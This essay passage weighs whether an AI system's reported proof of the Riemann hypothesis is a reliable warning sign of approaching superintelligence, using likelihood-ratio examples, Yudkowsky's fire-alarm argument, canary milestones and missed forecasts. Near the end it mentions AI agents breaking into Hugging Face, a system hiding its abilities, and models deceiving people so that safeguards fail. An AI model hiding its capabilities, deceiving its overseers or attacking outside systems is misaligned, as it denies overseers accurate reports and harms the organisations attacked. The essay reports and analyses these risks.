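Researchers could do the same in mathematics with a model that has never seen the proof. They would give it related problems, first without the suspected key idea and then with it. If the model's success rate rose from one attempt in 1,000 to one in two, the idea would have made success 500 times as likely, which is about nine bits of hints on Timothy Gowers's measure. Lean could check the answers. Some runs should use an unrelated idea of the same length, as the comparison group that the chess study lacked, and the problems should not be minor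 variants of the original theorem.

If neither people nor a weaker model improved, the proof might contain no reusable idea, or it might contain one that neither can absorb. A further trial could help to separate these possibilities by giving the proof to a model as strong as the one that found it, but whose training text did not include it. If that model then solved many more of the related problems, while experts and weaker models solved no more than before, the proof would contain something useful that people could detect but not yet follow.

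## How reliable would novel insight be as a warning sign?

Even if people agreed that a proof's key idea was new, deep and the AI system's own, they would still have to decide how much the proof should change their minds about whether a quality superintelligence is near. That depends less on how impressive the idea is than on how often AI systems would have such ideas when no quality superintelligence is near.

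### What one sign is worth

A warning sign is an observation that is much more likely if a dangerous capability is near than if it isn't. The likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second, measures how strong the sign is.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a quality superintelligence is near. They expect an AI system to produce a deep new idea 80 per cent of the time if one is near, and 20 per cent of the time if not. In 1,000 such situations, a superintelligence is near in 50, and such an idea appears in 40 of those. It also appears in 190 of the other 950. So when the idea appears, a superintelligence is near in 40 cases out of 230, or about 17 per cent. If the idea would appear half the time even when no superintelligence is near, there are 475 false alarms, and the estimate rises only to about 8 per cent.

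| Kind of sign | Appears if superintelligence is near | Appears if it isn't | Estimate after seeing it | Estimate after not seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly specific | 80% | 20% | 17% | 1.3% |
| Common anyway | 80% | 50% | 8% | 2.1% |
| Very strict | 30% | 2% | 44% | 3.6% |

A very strict sign might be a new theory that other mathematicians adopt. In August 2026, OpenAI's Noam Brown said that its Astra model wasn't building new branches of mathematics, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. A new branch would be much stronger evidence. But on these numbers, someone who waits for one will miss 70 per cent of real cases, so its absence is only weak reassurance.

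Several signs together can be weaker evidence than they seem. Three independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would raise a probability of 5 per cent to about 77 per cent. But if the same training method produced three famous proofs, the second and third add little evidence beyond the first.

### Fire alarms and canaries

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted in 2017 that any sign would settle the matter. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three did nothing. In later versions, students who were alone reacted 75 per cent of the time, but those beside two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people fear looking foolish more than they doubt the fire. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than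 smoke is, but it lets everyone leave without embarrassment because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

Yudkowsky argues that AI will show signs of approaching general intelligence, but never one that everyone accepts, because a sceptic can always say that the latest feat turned out to be easy. The sceptic will often be right, since people misjudge how much thinking a task requires, and the first impressive tasks that machines manage tend to be the ones people misjudged most. He writes that when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, people learned mostly that a machine can play chess without general methods. He took AlphaGo more seriously because its methods were more general, but said nobody could know whether it meant that AGI was ten years away. Ten years later, in 2026, there was still no agreed answer.

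Yudkowsky adds that experts often can't tell when a breakthrough is close. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years off, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and ran one in 1942. Yudkowsky picked these examples, and many people who said a breakthrough was 50 years away were right, but he argues that the people who were wrong couldn't feel the difference at the time.

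One reader replied that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to. This seems to me the most useful objection to the essay, because it means an alarm doesn't have to be strong evidence. If governments and companies agreed in advance on what they would do when AI reached a certain milestone, the milestone could work as an alarm even while experts argued about what it meant.

The AI researcher Oren Etzioni was more hopeful. In a 2020 article, which *Response to Oren Etzioni* reproduces with a point-by-point reply, he proposed watching for "canaries", named after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. His canaries were four milestones for AI: framing its own learning problems, driving as well as people, doing a doctor's whole job, and holding a substantive conversation on a rich topic. He didn't count victories at Go, because people had done most of the work of framing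 the problem. He thought that once AI reached one of these milestones, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches before human-level AI arrived.

The reply accepts most of Etzioni's canaries as warning signs but doesn't accept that they would leave ample time before human-level AI. A system that could do everything a doctor does would need such general ability that human-level AI would already be close. By about 2023, chatbots could hold the kind of conversation Etzioni described, but people still disagreed about how near human-level AI was.

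*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a method for choosing warning signs. Experts list the milestones on the way to some event, then draw arrows from each milestone to the ones it would make possible. A canary is a milestone with many outgoing arrows, or a bottleneck that everything after it depends on. In a trial based on interviews with 25 experts, flexible memory was one candidate because it would help a system keep learning and revise what it had learned. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the trial's map of milestones themselves, and they call it far from definitive.

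*Artificial Canaries* favors accepting some false alarms to miss fewer real warnings. But it concedes that the method assumes a delay between one milestone and the next, and that some canaries might leave almost no delay.

By this method, the Riemann hypothesis would be an odd choice of warning sign. People picked it because it was famous and hard, and few other AI capabilities depend on having proved it. The ability to judge which unfinished ideas are promising would support many other capabilities. The proof is a good warning sign only if it shows that Claude has that ability, and without the logs nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the judgement was Alpöge's.

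### Was the Riemann hypothesis named in advance?

After the proof appeared, Yudkowsky wrote that the hypothesis was the one mathematical result people had named in advance, over three decades, as the obvious warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods behind the proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", which would include making better AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent. Bombs typically use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, but most of the work of enriching natural uranium to that level is done by the time it reaches 15 per cent.

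When an AI system solves a famous problem, a sceptic can ask how many others it failed on. Naming the problem in advance removes this doubt. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in thezvi that the doubt was reasonable for earlier results but not for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had singled it out before any system came close.

There is less evidence of what people said beforehand than Yudkowsky suggests. The clearest warning came from Andrew Sutherland, who later checked the proof's code. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, quotes him as saying in 2024 that an AI able to prove the hypothesis "is not one I'd want to meet", and that mathematicians' jobs would be the least of our problems.

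In December 2024, Yudkowsky himself told readers to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved the hypothesis, and to feel that way already, because the news was coming. This reasoning is sound. In the first example above, the estimate rises to 17 per cent in 23 cases out of 100 and falls to 1.3 per cent in the other 77, so the average is still 5 per cent. Anyone who is sure that a sign will eventually appear can learn only from its timing.

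Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a badly chosen goal, as Understanding AI points out. An AI system is told to prove the hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do so. In that story the system is dangerous before it proves anything, so the proof can't serve as a warning.

Häggström meant to cite a 2019 post by the blogger Scott Alexander as another early mention, then found that he had misremembered it. Alexander's example was P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. People can easily misremember a prediction as matching what later happened. Reaching a milestone is also weaker evidence the more milestones people have named. People had also named chess and Go as signs, and in 2021 Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about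 how soon AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Longterm Wiki.

One could also reply that the hypothesis was easier than people thought. Nate Soares, who like Yudkowsky has long warned about AI, accepts this but answers that much more efficient AI algorithms may then also be easier to find than expected. His answer works only if both problems are easier for the same reason. If the proof came from wide knowledge of the literature and a checker for every step, AI research would benefit from the same kind of knowledge, but only part of the work could be checked that way.

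### The forecasts that missed

Hardly anyone expected the proof in 2026. Understanding AI reports that after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) gave a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Days before the announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035, compared with the 2040s in July. Mowshowitz notes, however, that many people on the site rarely update their forecasts.

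Terence Tao suggested 2050 as the date for a solution. The New Indian Express reports that he expected a solution to need a new kind of AI as well as a new kind of mathematics. Mowshowitz dates the remark to 35 days before the proof, about ten days after OpenAI released its October results on zeta's zeros. Tao's date was wrong, but it's still unclear whether he was wrong about needing a new kind of mathematics. He said afterwards that people had learned "almost nothing mathematically" from the work.

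Claude did worse than Metaculus. When asked about a 40-day window, it put the chance of a proof at 0.05 per cent and said any estimate above 0.5 per cent would be badly miscalibrated. A constant daily chance that added up to 50 per cent over nine years would give about 0.8 per cent for 40 days. Claude later concluded that its biggest mistake was not considering that someone might be asking because the proof already existed.

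A few people did better. In December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet Daniel Litt $200 at even odds that a proof would arrive by the end of 2026, and won. In July, someone posting as Myk wrote a story in which the hypothesis is proved on 21 November 2026, the day Lean's developers said they were confident in the real proof. The same story has Gödel's theorem overturned the following February, so luck probably played a large part.

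Events forecast at 10 per cent should happen one time in ten, so the superforecasters' miss doesn't show that they were careless. A surprising result also isn't always strong evidence of danger. Someone might have put the chance that a superintelligence was near at 5 per cent, and the chance of the proof at 2 per cent if one was near and 1 per cent if not. The proof would have astonished them either way, but it should raise their estimate only to about 9.5 per cent.

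The forecasting misses may matter more for the 5 per cent starting estimate, because any such estimate depends on assumptions about how fast AI improves, and the usual assumptions were badly wrong about mathematics. Mowshowitz also thinks forecasters can overcorrect. He says betting markets overreacted when they raised the chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 from 5 per cent to more than 50 per cent within about a week.

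### Does mathematical ability carry over?

Yudkowsky's argument depends on a system being able to test AI research conclusively. It can for some of that research, since a program can measure within minutes whether new code runs faster or a small model learns better. But a method that helps a small model may not help a large one, and finding out can take weeks on thousands of chips, so nobody can try 5,000 ideas that way and keep the best.

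Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, reaches a similar conclusion based on the difficulty of AI research rather than its testability. The News International's *'Superintelligence is arriving'* quotes him as writing that AI research is "certainly much less intellectually demanding" than the Riemann hypothesis, and that models will therefore be clever enough to automate all of it. According to Business Today, he thinks the remaining obstacles to models outperforming the best people in every field are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

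Wang's precedent is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition that OpenAI's o3 model began to ace in December 2024. He says its hardest problems already took more raw intellect than everyday engineering or business tasks, and that developers spent the next two years supplying the missing knowledge and practical skills. If he is right, success in mathematics came well before success elsewhere, as a warning sign should. But this is one case, and it doesn't show that the mathematics caused the later gains. Wang also ranks very different kinds of work on a single scale of difficulty, and he counts experimentation among the details even though it may be the hardest part of AI research.

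The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested are consistent with this worry. They did all the engineering on two AI research questions but dropped reasonable ideas after weak experiments. They ran on models older than the one behind the Riemann proof, whichever model that was, so we can't infer from them what the newest systems would do.

Häggström expects AI systems to be good enough at AI research within months. He points out that they have advanced enormously in the past year in mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which all have much in common with AI research. This progress fits Yudkowsky's claim about testable work. It is weaker evidence that skill in one area carries over to another, because developers trained their models on all three.

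Kai Williams, who wrote Understanding AI's account of the proof, suggests that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields, so models might solve the hardest mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Williams also thinks the proof resembles the mathematical optimisation that improves AI models, so even models with this limit might be able to improve AI, which makes the limit less reassuring.

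Grant Sanderson, who runs 3Blue1Brown, raised a related doubt on the Dwarkesh Podcast before the proof existed. He recalled how the number theorist Hugh Montgomery described a formula for the spacing of zeta's zeros to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who recognised it from his own field. Sanderson said that if a solution came from a connection of that kind, the skill behind it would be quite different from what office work requires.

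Results from other fields are mixed. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists proofs that separate major classes in algebraic complexity theory, along with proposals in physics, all from ten days in November. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* suggests that AI does well on questions settled by deduction and worse on those settled by experiment. Theoretical computer science is entirely deductive and has had a run of major results, while the quantum gravity paper did not convince physicists. AI research falls between these two fields because it relies on both deduction and experiment.

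The most direct evidence would be a change in how fast AI companies do research. Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its own research pace. That counts against the idea that research has already accelerated dramatically, but a company working 1.8 times as fast would also report no doubling. A cleaner test of whether mathematical skill transfers to research would take two copies of one model, give one extra training in mathematics alone, and have both carry out the same unpublished research projects.

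### Could the proof be good news?

In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Snider (2026) agrees that AI progress will be fast but denies that the proof makes disaster more likely. He calls it "a lucky ordering for safety" that AI became superhuman at research before it could act broadly and independently in the world. He also thinks Claude stayed trustworthy while working for weeks with little supervision. If so, people might use such a system to work out how to make more powerful systems safe before they exist.

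A reader asked how research differs from acting in the world, since neither needs a robot. Snider himself mentions that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. He says the security measures that followed made a similar theft of mathematical work less likely. That suggests the agents could already act independently, and that restrictions helped produce the good behaviour he describes. His evidence about Claude is mostly that no scandal reached the news.

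Another reader argued that the proof is excellent news if making AI safe is about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, but not if it is much harder or impossible. Safety research is also harder to check than mathematics, because Lean can reject a false proof but no program can confirm that a safety method will still work on a system smarter than its designers.

Snider's argument is about what happens after the warning sign appears, so it doesn't make the sign less reliable. He accepts the proof as evidence that more powerful systems are coming soon.

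### How the sign can fail

A warning sign is useful only if it comes early enough. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, never expected to see OpenAI's October result on zeta's zeros in his lifetime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Anyone who took that result as a warning had 45 days before the full proof. In August, Anthropic had published Claude's failed attempt, and Bruce Schneier and his co-author wrote on Schneier on Security that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". The public also hears last. According to Alpöge's timeline, the generalised hypothesis was proved four days before he announced it, and Anthropic had the model for longer than that.

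The proof prompted some calls for action. Within days, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an industry-wide cap on AI development, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. But nobody had agreed beforehand what should happen if the hypothesis was settled, so every response had to begin with an argument about what the proof meant.

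False alarms are likely if mathematics simply suits machines. Around the end of 2025, AGI Friday's *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall* argued that AI will beat people at any task with clear enough criteria for success. Its author had earlier asked whether AI would stall before or after mastering all of mathematics, and now expected it to master mathematics soon. If AI can do that and then stall, it would often produce deep theorems when superintelligence was not near, as in the example where the estimate rises only to 8 per cent.

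Outsiders may also miss the warning sign because AI companies can keep novel insights secret. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he has "specific information" that AI companies are holding back major cryptographic results, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *You Won’t Have Access to the AI Frontier for Much Longer*. He describes those results as harmless but takes seriously rumours of others that would be immediately dangerous. Companies have good reason not to publish a way to break the world's ciphers, so outsiders may be least likely to see the most alarming insights.

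An AI system might hide its ability too. Snider believes that if Claude had claimed the hypothesis was beyond it, Alpöge would not have noticed. He offers this as evidence of Claude's good character, but it also means that a less honest system could have hidden the warning sign. OhmyNews' *인류 지능 넘어선 AI, 우리는 '사육장의 소' 신세 될까* (2026) relays an Axios report in which an unnamed researcher warns that models much cleverer than people could deceive them, and that many current safeguards would then stop working.

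Finally, an AI system can be dangerous without any new ideas. METR found that about 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, and the harm to the company didn't depend on whether any of them had an original idea. Suppose the 5 per cent in the first example covers every kind of dangerous system, and half of those are dangerous only because they are fast or numerous. If that half shows novel insight no more often than harmless systems do, seeing novel insight raises the estimate to about 12 per cent instead of 17. Not seeing it lowers the estimate only to about 3 per cent, more than twice the figure in the first example.
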